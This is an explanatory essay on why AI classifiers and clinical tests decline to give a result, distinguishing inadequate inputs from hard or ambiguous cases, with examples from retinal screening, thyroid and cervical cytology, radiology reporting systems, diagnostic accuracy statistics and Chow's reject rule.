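# When AI systems decline to answer: inadequate inputs versus hard tasks

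## What separates a bad input from a hard task?

Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, is one of the main ways diabetes causes sight loss. Screening programmes look for it by photographing the retina. Software can now grade many of those photographs without a doctor, but it sometimes declines to give a grade. Suppose it declines to grade two photographs. The first is blurred because the patient moved. The second is sharp, but it shows one small red dot that could be a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel wall) or a haemorrhage (a leak of blood into the retina). Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, report that specialists often disagree over this distinction, and that in an otherwise healthy eye it determines whether the patient has mild or moderate disease.

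A system abstains when it declines to give an answer or a diagnosis. In the simplest designs, a program abstains when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can abstain in more ways. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, counts as abstention any response that doesn't directly answer the question, whether it is a bare "I don't know" or a partial answer that points out what the question leaves open.

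The cause matters because it decides what should happen next. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical software should be able to say "I don't know" so that staff can seek human expertise or collect more data. Those are different errands. The patient with the smeared photograph needs a new one, and a specialist's time is wasted on the old one. The patient with the red dot needs the specialist, because a new photograph would show the same dot. (Chatbots also decline on grounds of policy or possible harm, which Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, file under human values, and those refusals have no bearing on whether anyone could answer the question.)

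The remaining abstentions can have three causes. The input may be inadequate, meaning that it lacks the information needed to answer the question. The model may be limited, meaning that the input contains enough information but this model cannot use it reliably. Or the case may be inherently ambiguous, meaning that even an expert reader with the best obtainable input of that kind could not settle it.

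The smeared photograph is plainly an inadequate input. The red dot is harder to place, but a study by Krause and colleagues gives some idea of how such cases divide. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every one on which they differed until they agreed. Individually, each specialist caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the photographs that the final consensus rated moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only in discussion. If the consensus was right, those photographs contained the necessary information and good readers had missed it. The specialists also found photographs that they could not grade using the written definitions, such as one of an eye with numerous haemorrhages that might count as moderate or as severe. They resolved many of these by agreeing on more precise definitions, so some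 of what looks like ambiguity in an eye is vagueness in the grading scale.

### Two tests

Two tests help separate bad inputs from hard tasks. The better-input test is whether a better input would let the same model answer. The better-reader test is whether an expert or a stronger model could answer from the same input. Each test has a yes-or-no result, so together they have four possible outcomes.

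| | An expert or stronger model could answer from the same input | No reader could answer from the same input |
|---|---|---|
| A better input would let this model answer | Input below this model's tolerance but not an expert's. Medical: a slightly hazy retinal photograph that a specialist can still grade. Language model: a tilted, blurry picture of a soup can that sighted people recognise and the model does not. | Inadequate input. Medical: a retinal photograph smeared by movement. Language model: a question about a dog's dose, prescribed per kilogram, that omits the dog's weight. |
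| A better input would not let this model answer | Model limitation. Medical: a sharp photograph of a red dot that specialists can identify and the software cannot. Language model: a small model that fails on documents from which a larger one answers correctly. | This kind of test cannot settle the case. Medical: swelling of the central retina, judged from a single flat photograph. Language model: which way a fair coin will land. |

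Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, in a question that omits the dog's weight. Even a vet could not work out the dose without the weight, but almost any model could if it were given.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that some failures come from the model rather than its input. The researchers studied systems that fetch documents and have a language model answer from them, and sorted the cases by whether the documents held enough information. When they did, the larger models of the day, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did very well. Smaller ones, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often invented an answer or abstained, which fetching better documents would not have prevented.

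The soup can is an example of a common problem. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models (models that take pictures as well as text) on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model correctly identified 98% of products in clean photographs, 75% in photographs with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and 69% in photographs with several flaws at once. Sighted people could recognise some of the pictures that no model could identify. For these, the user can either take another photograph or ask a person to look at the existing one, and the sensible choice is whichever takes less effort.

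In *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023) ran grading software on eye photographs from an Aboriginal health service in Perth. Of the photographs that a panel of three specialists could grade for retinopathy, the software rejected about 5.5% as ungradable, while a single specialist rejected under 1%. With cleaner photographs, the software would presumably have given a result for many of the patients whose images it rejected, but the study used stored images, so nobody could retake them to check.

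When neither remedy helps, the usual next step is a different kind of test. Krause and colleagues note that macular oedema, the swelling in the table, generally requires stereoscopic images or optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. A flat photograph does not show thickness, however sharp it is. The coin is a purer case. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as an example in which neither more context nor more training would improve on a 50% guess. Kirichenko and colleagues make much the same distinction in their benchmark, separating questions with "underspecified context", which more detail would make answerable, from questions whose answer would stay unknown whatever detail the user added.

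Both tests need a limit on what counts as "better". Without one, a better input could have the answer written on it, and every abstention could be blamed on the input. A reasonable limit is the best obtainable input of the same kind, though even that depends on what the person wants to know. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains pairs of simulated videos in which a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine. In some, dice are tumbling and the clip stops before they settle. A sharper clip would not help, because tiny differences in the starting position grow into different results, but a longer clip would show the answer. The input is therefore incomplete if the question is how the dice landed. If someone wants a forecast while the dice are still in the air, the longer clip does not exist yet, and the case belongs with the coin.

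In imaging science, the theoretical limit on a reader's performance is set by the ideal observer, a mathematical decision-maker that makes the best possible use of the data. According to *A Hybrid Approach for Approximating the Ideal Observer for Joint Signal Detection*, its performance depends on the data and the task, not on a human reader's abilities. If the ideal observer cannot find a lesion, the data do not contain the information needed to find it. *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds* describes the ideal observer's score on the raw measurements as a ceiling that no method of reconstructing the image can raise. Similarly, software that sharpens a blurred photograph may help a weak reader, but it cannot recover what the camera failed to record.

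Clinics have to rely on experts rather than ideal observers to judge whether a photograph is readable, and experts disagree. Chia and colleagues revisited an earlier study in which several three-person panels assessed the same photographs. On average, one panel called only 44% of the photographs ungradable that another panel had. A verdict that "no expert could read this" therefore depends a good deal on which experts gave it.

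A correct answer also doesn't prove that the input was adequate. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient, presumably by drawing on their training or by luck. Passing the better-reader test should therefore require answering reliably from what the input contains.

Researchers score abstention with different causes in mind. AbstentionBench labels each question, and abstaining is correct if the question has no definite answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) counts an abstention as correct whenever the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly. If a model declines a solvable algebra problem that it would have got wrong, the abstention is correct under this second measure but incorrect in AbstentionBench.

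### Adequate for which question?

A photograph of a street may be clear enough to count the people in it but too coarse to read the sign behind them. Whether an input is adequate depends on the question, so a quality score for the photograph alone cannot capture it. In medical physics, *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* describes the accepted framework as judging an imaging system by how well a specified observer performs a specified task.

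The panel could grade 1,483 of the 1,682 eye photographs from Perth (88.2%) for retinopathy but only 1,391 (82.7%) for macular oedema. The camera and patients were the same for both.

Joren and colleagues define the idea for text. A question and its context together have sufficient context if and only if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the context. In their example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille settles it. The original sentence was already enough to answer which city Ali lives in.

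Photographs by blind people show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had crowdworkers examine 39,181 pictures that blind users had sent to an app for help. The workers judged 14.8% too poor to recognise. When the sender had asked a specific question about one of these pictures, the question was still answerable about 41% of the time. For example, the colour of a shirt may be visible even when the shirt is too blurred to describe.

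Inputs also fail in different ways, and each needs a different fix. In a degraded input, blur, glare or noise has obscured the information, so the sender should capture it again. An incomplete input lacks a part: the label is outside the frame, or the dog's weight is not in the message. Someone has to supply that part, and a sharper copy of the rest won't help. A missing input never arrived, as when an attachment fails to upload. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately created a version of this by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A contradictory input contains claims that cannot all be true, or a question that conflicts with the evidence. For example, some of Pramono and colleagues' questions ask about a ball of a colour that no ball in the video has. The video is fine, so the person asking has to correct the question.

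Incomplete inputs may well be the larger problem in practice. Chiu and colleagues found that only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions they studied came with an unrecognisable picture. They attribute the rest to content missing from an otherwise recognisable view. A check for blur alone would pass most of those pictures without telling the user what was wrong.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

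Machine learning has an older pair of terms that seems to make the same distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to noise or missing information in the data, and epistemic uncertainty to what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

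Inadequate inputs correspond only roughly to aleatoric uncertainty, and model limitations only roughly to epistemic uncertainty. Textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, yet a clinic can easily retake a blurred photograph. The confusion comes from the phrase "more data", which can mean more training examples or more information about the patient being examined. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance that remains in the answer Y once the input x is given. More training examples don't change this variance, but a different x can. In the paper's example, the uncertainty in a fair die roll is purely aleatoric if nothing further is measured, but no aleatoric uncertainty would remain if someone could measure every relevant physical quantity.

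Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement but can be told apart when a second is added. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more training data, so an extra measurement can lower aleatoric uncertainty while raising epistemic uncertainty.

Research on models that can decline to answer uses categories that do not separate bad inputs from hard tasks. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity rejection includes cases where a needed measurement is missing and cases where the model is too simple for the pattern. Novelty rejection includes both the output of a broken sensor and a good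 record of a situation that the training set never covered. A nurse told only that the software found a photograph "ambiguous" or "novel" would therefore not know whether to take another one.

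## How do clinicians report tests they cannot read and tests they cannot interpret?

The Bethesda System, which pathologists use to report cervical smears, dates from 1988 and introduced a separate statement on whether the sample was adequate. Thyroid specialists later adopted a similar system, and radiologists have their own for several kinds of scan. Most of these systems have one category for a test that nobody could read and another for a readable test whose findings leave the diagnosis open.

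### Thyroid needle biopsy

Up to half of adults may have a lump, or nodule, in the thyroid gland, and most are harmless. To find the harmful ones, a doctor draws cells from the nodule with a fine needle and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. Pathologists in many countries report the result using the Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology, whose third edition appeared in 2023. *Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (Han and Fan, 2023) lists the cancer risk and the usual next step for each of the system's six categories.

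| Category | Average cancer risk (range) | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiagnostic | 13% (5–20%) | Repeat the biopsy, guided by ultrasound |
| Benign | 4% (2–7%) | Follow-up by examination and ultrasound |
| Atypia of undetermined significance | 22% (13–30%) | Repeat biopsy, molecular testing, removal of half the gland for diagnosis, or surveillance |
| Follicular neoplasm | 30% (23–34%) | Molecular testing, or removal of half the gland for diagnosis |
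| Suspicious for malignancy | 74% (67–83%) | Molecular testing, or removal of half or nearly all of the gland |
| Malignant | 97% (97–100%) | Removal of half or nearly all of the gland |

"Nondiagnostic" is the category for inadequate samples. An adequate sample normally has at least six groups of follicular cells, which line the thyroid's hormone-producing sacs, with at least ten well-preserved and well-stained cells in each group. An inadequate sample is a degraded input if clotted blood hides the cells or they dried out on the slide. It is an incomplete input if the needle missed the nodule or drew up only fluid from a cyst, even if the slide looks good.

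The 2023 edition has separate words for these problems. In *Nondiagnostic*, Crothers, Johnson and colleagues (2023) use "unsatisfactory" only in the statement about adequacy, to describe a specimen with no diagnostic information. "Nondiagnostic" is the broader term and the only one used as the diagnosis. A technically good specimen can still be nondiagnostic if it does not represent the nodule.

The minimum of sixty cells is a convention, and Crothers and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists have not agreed on how many cells are enough. In *3rd edition*, an update from a committee of the College of American Pathologists, Manucha, Sharma and Tabbara (2024) report that the third edition keeps the old number and includes a call for better studies.

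The minimum number of cells no longer applies if any of the cells look abnormal. *Thyroid cytology*, a practical guide for pathologists, recommends reporting even rare, isolated abnormal cells as atypia in a sample that would otherwise be nondiagnostic. A few abnormal cells are a good reason to look further, even in a sample too small to show that the whole nodule is free of cancer. Other information about the patient can also affect whether a sample is adequate. Han and Fan note that a sample of cyst fluid alone is nondiagnostic but may be clinically adequate if the ultrasound shows a simple cyst.

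Pathologists use "atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS) for samples in which they can see something worrying but cannot say what it is. *Atypia of undetermined significance* (Krane, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the lowest-risk of three indeterminate categories, reserved for abnormalities too slight for "follicular neoplasm" or "suspicious for malignancy". Manucha and colleagues warn against using AUS merely because a sample is poor. If a specimen has few cells or is obscured by blood and clotting, and no cell is truly abnormal, the pathologist should call it nondiagnostic or benign.

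Neither result is reassuring. The average risk of cancer after a nondiagnostic biopsy is about three times the risk after a benign one, so a clinic that treated a nondiagnostic biopsy as benign would be making a serious mistake. The percentages are rough, at least for AUS. Surgeons mostly remove the nodules that look worrying, so a risk calculated only from removed nodules is too high. Assuming that every nodule left in place is benign makes the estimate too low.

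### Does repeating the biopsy help?

If nondiagnostic results come from inadequate inputs, a second biopsy should usually be diagnostic. Manucha and colleagues report that an early repeat yields diagnostic material in up to 80% of cases, and the third edition no longer advises waiting three months. *Impact of Operator Specialization and On‐Site Evaluation on Nondiagnostic Thyroid Fine‐Needle Aspiration* reports a similar rate at one hospital, where 54 of 66 repeat biopsies (82%) moved the patient out of the nondiagnostic category. But only about a third of the hospital's 182 nondiagnostic results led to a documented repeat within the study period.

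In *A comparative analysis of core needle biopsy and repeat fine needle aspiration*, repeating the fine-needle biopsy produced a diagnosis for only 27% of patients whose first sample was nondiagnostic, compared with 82% in the hospital study. Part of the gap arises because the hospital study counted AUS and follicular neoplasm as diagnoses and the comparative study did not. Counting these results raises the comparative study's rate to 50% (52 of 104 repeats), while excluding them lowers the hospital's to 71%. A large gap remains under either rule, so the chance that a repeat biopsy will help evidently varies a good deal between clinics or patients.

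Six of the hospital's 66 patients went from nondiagnostic to atypia of undetermined significance (AUS). The better input let the pathologist read their samples, but the samples turned out to be hard to interpret.

A core biopsy, which uses a thicker needle to take a sliver of tissue, did better in the comparative study, giving a diagnosis for 62% of the nondiagnostic group. But doctors may have chosen it for the more worrying nodules, so the needle may not account for the whole difference. Of the 98 patients who had a core biopsy, 49 had a suspicious or malignant result, compared with 7 of the 104 who had another fine-needle biopsy.

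A repeat biopsy can often settle an AUS result, so a better reader is not the only remedy. *The clinical value of repeat ultrasound-guided fine-needle aspiration biopsy* cites a pooled analysis of 3,932 nodules in which a repeat biopsy moved about 70% of AUS results into a more definite category. Each pass of the needle collects different cells, so a second sample provides new information even when the first was readable.

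A better sample would therefore help in some AUS cases more than in others. If the first sample was scant or poorly preserved, another biopsy is more likely to help. If it had plenty of well-preserved cells with mild changes throughout, molecular testing, which looks for cancer-related mutations, may be the better choice. A pathologist can explain which situation applies in the written report, but readers can't tell from the category name alone.

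Follicular neoplasm comes closest to an inherently ambiguous case. The growth may be a harmless adenoma or, less often, a carcinoma, and Han and Fan state that pathologists cannot tell which from a needle sample. The difference is whether the tumour has invaded the capsule around it, which a pathologist can check only in surgically removed tissue. The usual next steps therefore do not include another biopsy.

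### Who has to improve?

Reporting the two kinds of result separately also helps a clinic see whether its problem is inadequate samples or samples that are hard to interpret. The British consensus statement *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses different codes but makes the same division. Thy1 means nondiagnostic, and Thy3a is one of the indeterminate results. The statement recommends that clinics audit their nondiagnostic rate and aim for at least 85% adequate samples. If two or more biopsies of a suspicious-looking nodule come back as Thy1, the team may consider a core biopsy.

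A high nondiagnostic rate points mainly to how the clinic takes and prepares samples, although some nodules are difficult to sample, whereas a high AUS rate points to how people read the slides. Han and Fan cite a proposal that AUS should make up less than 10% of a laboratory's thyroid diagnoses, so that readers don't overuse the category when they are unsure. But laboratories that use AUS less often tend to use "nondiagnostic" more, which suggests that laboratories draw the line between the two differently when a sample is limited.

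Terminology is also inconsistent. *The 2023 Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (2023) describes giving each category a single name as the most important change in the third edition. Yet Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, a patient publication of the American Thyroid Association, defines a "non-diagnostic" biopsy as one with some atypical cells but not enough for a diagnosis. Under the Bethesda System, that description fits atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) much better. A patient who reads both could easily misunderstand what went wrong with the biopsy.

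### Cervical smears, liver scans and heart scans

Cervical screening has the same division. A smear is unsatisfactory if it contains too few cells to evaluate, which happens in about 2% of samples according to ASCCP, an American professional society that publishes guidelines on abnormal screening results. The causes include poor technique, inflammation, blood and too much lubricant. A smear is ASC-US ("atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance") if the pathologist sees changes that suggest a precancerous lesion but are not enough to diagnose one. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, lists repeat cytology and a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers, as the follow-up for ASC-US.

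After an unsatisfactory smear, ASCCP recommends repeating the screening as soon as convenient and within four months. It used to advise waiting at least two months, but withdrew that advice because a delay could harm a patient who already has cancer. If the second smear is also unsatisfactory, ASCCP recommends switching to a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification.

An unsatisfactory smear can cast doubt on an HPV test taken with it. After an ASC-US result, a negative HPV test is useful evidence that the abnormal cells are less worrying. But when the smear is unsatisfactory, ASCCP does not accept a negative HPV test and recommends repeating both, presumably because a swab that collected too few cells for the microscope may also have collected too few for the virus test.

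The system for reporting cervical tests once had a middle category for adequacy, "satisfactory but limited by". The 2001 revision removed it and kept only "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" (Apgar, Zoschnick and Wright, 2003, *The 2001 Bethesda System Terminology*).

Radiologists can be tempted to give a firm reading of a bad scan. A columnist in Diagnostic Imaging describes a colleague who would report "no embolism", meaning no clot in the lungs, just as confidently when the patient had moved and the contrast dye was badly timed as when the scan was perfect. The doctor who ordered the scan would have no way of knowing whether the finding came from a good scan or a bad one.

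LI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for people at high risk of liver cancer, has separate categories for inadequate images and uncertain findings. In the 2018 version for CT and MRI, a radiologist assigns LR-NC, for "not categorizable", when images are missing or too degraded to tell whether a finding is probably benign or probably malignant. LR-3 means that the images are adequate and the finding has an intermediate probability of cancer. A radiologist who can't decide between two categories chooses the less certain one, so doubt about the finding itself moves a case towards LR-3. Another scan should follow within three months for LR-NC and within three to six months for LR-3.

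A scan of the heart's arteries covers many stretches of artery, and only some may be readable. Under CAD-RADS 2.0, the 2022 edition of the reporting system for coronary CT, a partial view can establish that disease is present but cannot rule it out, as in the thyroid rule. If the readable parts contain no narrowing of 50% or more, the radiologist classifies the whole study as CAD-RADS N, for "nondiagnostic", because there could be a serious narrowing in the unreadable part. If the readable parts do contain one, the radiologist grades it and adds N as a modifier, as in CAD-RADS 3/N.

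### The awkward case of BI-RADS 0

Mammography reports separate the two cases less clearly. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast imaging, has a category 0 for "incomplete" examinations. A radiologist may use it because the woman moved and blurred the picture, because earlier mammograms needed for comparison are missing, or because a clear picture shows something that needs more views.

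All three cases call for more input, but a different person has to supply it in each. A technician can retake the blurred picture, and an office clerk may be able to get the old mammograms from another hospital without the woman coming back. In the third case, the original picture is fine, and the radiologist has found a possible abnormality in it that could be a tumour or just overlapping tissue. A woman who hears only that her mammogram was "incomplete" cannot tell whether the clinic has lost her old films or seen a suspicious shadow.

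Since September 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration's mammography rules have partly addressed this confusion by separating "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation" from "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison". A clinic that uses the second label must issue a final assessment within 30 days, even if it can't get the earlier mammograms. Neither label distinguishes a blurred image from a suspicious finding, so readers still need the radiologist's written comments to tell them apart.

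### How should accuracy studies count tests with no result?

Researchers usually summarise a diagnostic test with two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Both require every result to be positive or negative, so researchers have to decide what to do with results that are neither.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, divide inconclusive test results into two kinds. In an invalid inconclusive result, the key feature is missing, obscured or untrustworthy, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine culture, or nobody recorded a result. A valid inconclusive result comes from an adequate test whose answer falls in the middle, such as a blood level of BNP, a heart-failure marker, between 167 and 462 nanograms per litre. Heart failure is unlikely below that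 range and likely above it.

They expect a valid inconclusive test to be inconclusive again if repeated, apart from random variation and changes in the patient. That makes sense for a blood level. But one of their examples is a thyroid biopsy with overlapping benign and malignant features, and the 70% reclassification rate for AUS suggests that results can vary greatly between samples.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend adding a third row to the usual table of positives and negatives for valid inconclusive results, divided into diseased and healthy people. They recommend reporting invalid results outside the table, with their causes and frequencies. The causes matter because the disease itself may make a test unreadable. In one study they cite, ultrasound images of the aortic valve were harder to interpret when the valve was heavily calcified. Calcification is part of the disease the doctors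 were looking for, so excluding those patients would remove some of the sickest.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the disease.

| Test result | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54 | 37 |
| Negative | 6 | 703 |
| Unreadable | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

When the test can be read, it detects 54 of 60 diseased people and wrongly flags only 37 of 740 healthy ones. The other 200 people have unreadable results, and the accuracy of the whole programme depends on how those results are counted.

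| What happens to unreadable tests | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers exclude them | 54 of 60 (90%) | 703 of 740 (95%) | 91 |
| The clinic treats them as negative | 54 of 100 (54%) | 863 of 900 (96%) | 91 |
| The clinic refers them all | 94 of 100 (94%) | 703 of 900 (78%) | 291 |

The 90% figure is correct for people with a readable test, but it would badly mislead a clinic that sends everyone else home, because that clinic would miss 46 of its 100 diseased patients. A clinic that refers everyone who tests positive or has no readable test would refer 94 of the 100, but 40 of them would reach a specialist without the test having detected anything. It would also refer many more people without the disease. Only 32% of the 291 people it refers would be diseased, compared with 59% of the 91 people with a positive test.

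The test finds so few of the diseased people in this example partly because the unreadable tests are not a random sample. One in five people with unreadable tests has the disease, compared with 7.5% of those with readable tests. If unreadable tests occurred at random, only 20 of those 200 people would have the disease. The other 80 diseased people would have readable tests, and the test would find 90% of them, or 72 instead of 54. Sensitivity among readable tests is the same in both cases, so it does not show this difference.

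Real non-results are often not random either. *Elderly age and male gender as risk factors for Non Diagnostic cytology* links nondiagnostic thyroid biopsies to older age and male sex. The same problem arises in trials of retinal AI, where some eyes are never graded.

The effect is just as large for valid inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues reanalysed a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. Of the 747 results, 111 were valid but inconclusive. Without them, sensitivity was 94%, specificity was close to 100%, and 99% of positive scans were correct. But the researchers wanted to know whether the scan could replace cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder through a thin tube. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a cystoscopy, so Shinkins and colleagues counted them as positive. Sensitivity was then 95%, but specificity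 fell to 83% and only 58% of positives were correct.

In that study, 10 of the 111 patients with inconclusive scans (9%) had bladder cancer, compared with about 20% of all the patients, so an inconclusive scan was mild evidence against cancer. In the made-up example, an unreadable test raised the chance of disease from 10% to 20%. A non-result can therefore raise or lower the chance of disease, and researchers can tell which only by counting the diseased and healthy people among the non-results. The CT researchers also had five scans that failed for technical reasons. They left these out of the accuracy figures after finding no link with cancer, but still reported how many there were and why they had failed.

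Some researchers prefer to include every patient whom the test was meant to diagnose, an approach known as "intention to diagnose". Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, examined whether this handles unreadable coronary CT scans better than the usual two-row table. In the strictest form, the analyst counts an unreadable test as a miss if the patient is diseased and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. On the made-up figures, this gives a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 78%, the worst number from each column of the table. No clinic would treat unreadable tests this way, since it would have to send the diseased patients home and refer the healthy ones, but the calculation gives a lower limit on how well the test could perform.

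### What the reporting guidelines require

STARD is a checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies. The original 2003 version already included an instruction to report how indeterminate and missing results were handled. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% had reported these results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers disagreed about what the instruction meant.

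The 2015 revision has an item for indeterminate results, covering both the test under study and the reference test that establishes who is really ill, and a separate item for missing data. The EQUATOR Network's guide to the first item, *Indeterminate results*, cites the paper by Shinkins and colleagues, but the item requires less than they advise. An author can satisfy it by writing that the team excluded all unreadable tests, without giving the causes or saying how many of the affected patients had the disease.

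*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the checklist to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI keeps the core principles of the original and adds recommendations on data sources, labelling, preprocessing and performance on outside data.

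Preprocessing and data sources affect input quality. If a team removes blurred images while assembling its dataset, the software cannot reject them, and the published accuracy resembles the "exclude" row of the table above without any visible exclusions. Readers can detect this only if the team describes how it selected the images. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials of AI, is more explicit and requires investigators to describe how they assessed and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data.

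The STARD principle on indeterminate results extends naturally to software that abstains, so authors should state how they handled the cases it declined. A single total would satisfy that principle but would combine smeared photographs with sharp ones that were too difficult for the model. Following Shinkins and colleagues would mean reporting the two groups separately, each divided into diseased and healthy patients, which requires a record of why the software declined each case.

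## How does a model decide when to decline?

Most software that can abstain does so when the probability the model assigns to its best answer falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a non-answer. The engineer C. K. Chow worked on this problem in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and declining carries a penalty of d. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. Declining has the lower expected penalty when 1 − p > d, so Chow's rule is to decline when **p < 1 − d**.

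For example, a clinic might decide that declining to grade a photograph is 0.15 times as bad as grading it wrongly. The confidence threshold for answering is then 0.85. If the model is 90% sure of its grade, answering has an expected loss of 0.10, which is less than the 0.15 for declining, so it should answer. If it is 80% sure, the expected loss from answering is 0.20, so it should decline.

The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others, as is usual in medicine. Suppose that the penalty is 5 for missing a diseased eye, 1 for a false alarm and still 0.15 for declining. If the probability of disease is q, the average penalty is 5q for calling the eye healthy and 1 − q for calling it diseased. Declining has the lowest average penalty when q is between 0.03 and 0.85. A model that is 95% sure an eye is healthy should therefore decline, although it would have answered when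 both errors had the same penalty.

The rule gives the best possible trade-off only if the probabilities are accurate. It also ignores why p is low. A smeared photograph and a sharp one with a puzzling red dot might both get a top probability of 60%, and the rule would decline both with the same penalty, d. But retaking a photograph while the patient is still in the chair takes a few minutes, whereas a referral can mean weeks of waiting. A clinic that knew the cause could set a separate d for each.

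### Coverage and selective risk

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe a model that can decline as a pair of functions, one that gives an answer and one that gives a confidence score. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

A hypothetical model grades 1,000 photographs. Its confidence is 98% for each of 500 grades, 90% for 200, 80% for 150 and 60% for the last 150. Its confidence is accurate, so 10, 20, 30 and 60 of these grades are wrong, respectively.

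| Model declines below | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | Total cost if d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 100% | 120 | 12% | 0 | 120 |
| 75% confidence | 85% | 60 | 7.1% | 90 | 82.5 |
| 85% confidence | 70% | 30 | 4.3% | 210 | 75 |
| 95% confidence | 50% | 10 | 2% | 390 | 85 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. Lowering coverage removes errors, but the model has to decline more photographs for each error removed. The first 150 declined photographs include 60 errors, while the last 200 include 20. The total penalty is lowest at 85% coverage, as Chow's rule predicts.

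Chow's 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate alone. In the example, lowering the threshold from 85% to 75% brings in 150 photographs with a 20% chance of error each, which adds 30 errors. This calculation doesn't require checking the answers, provided that the model's confidence is accurate.

An ideal selector would do much better than this model. The model gets 880 photographs right, so a selector that always ranked right answers above wrong ones could answer 88% of cases without error. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real systems fall short of that ideal and trace the shortfall to five sources: answers that can't be predicted from the input, models too weak to learn the pattern, confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order, chance variation from small test sets, and a final category that covers imperfect training and changes in the data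 after training.

Rabanser and Papernot define the first two sources, which look much like bad inputs and limited models, as averages over all the cases a system accepts. These averages can help a developer decide whether to pay for better labels or a larger model, but they don't show which problem affects a particular patient.

Developers often try to improve abstention by recalibrating the model, or adjusting its reported confidence to match how often it is right. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual methods barely improve the risk-coverage curve, because they rarely change how cases rank by confidence. If the model had reported 90%, 80%, 70% and 55% confidence for the four groups above, it could still have declined the same photographs in the same order. Recalibration does matter for Chow's rule, because its threshold of 1 − d makes sense only if the probabilities are accurate.

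By declining some cases, a system can get its error rate below the Bayes error, the lowest rate possible for a classifier that must always answer. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, study how many cases a system must decline to do this. In their model of two overlapping bell-shaped classes, the share of cases it must decline shrinks towards zero as the target error does, provided the classes are more than half as far apart as a classifier that always answers would need to reach the same target.

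### Learning when to decline

A developer can also train the part of the system that decides whether to answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe three designs. A separated rejector is a filter that examines the input before the main model does. A dependent rejector uses the main model's output, as Chow's rule does. An integrated rejector is part of the main model, which learns to answer and to decline at the same time, as in SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, two methods from 2019.

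The design affects how much anyone can learn about why a model declined. If a separate filter rejected the input, we know the input failed the filter's check, whatever that check was. An integrated model may make better decisions because its parts adapt to each other, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that the effects of those parts can't be told apart afterwards.

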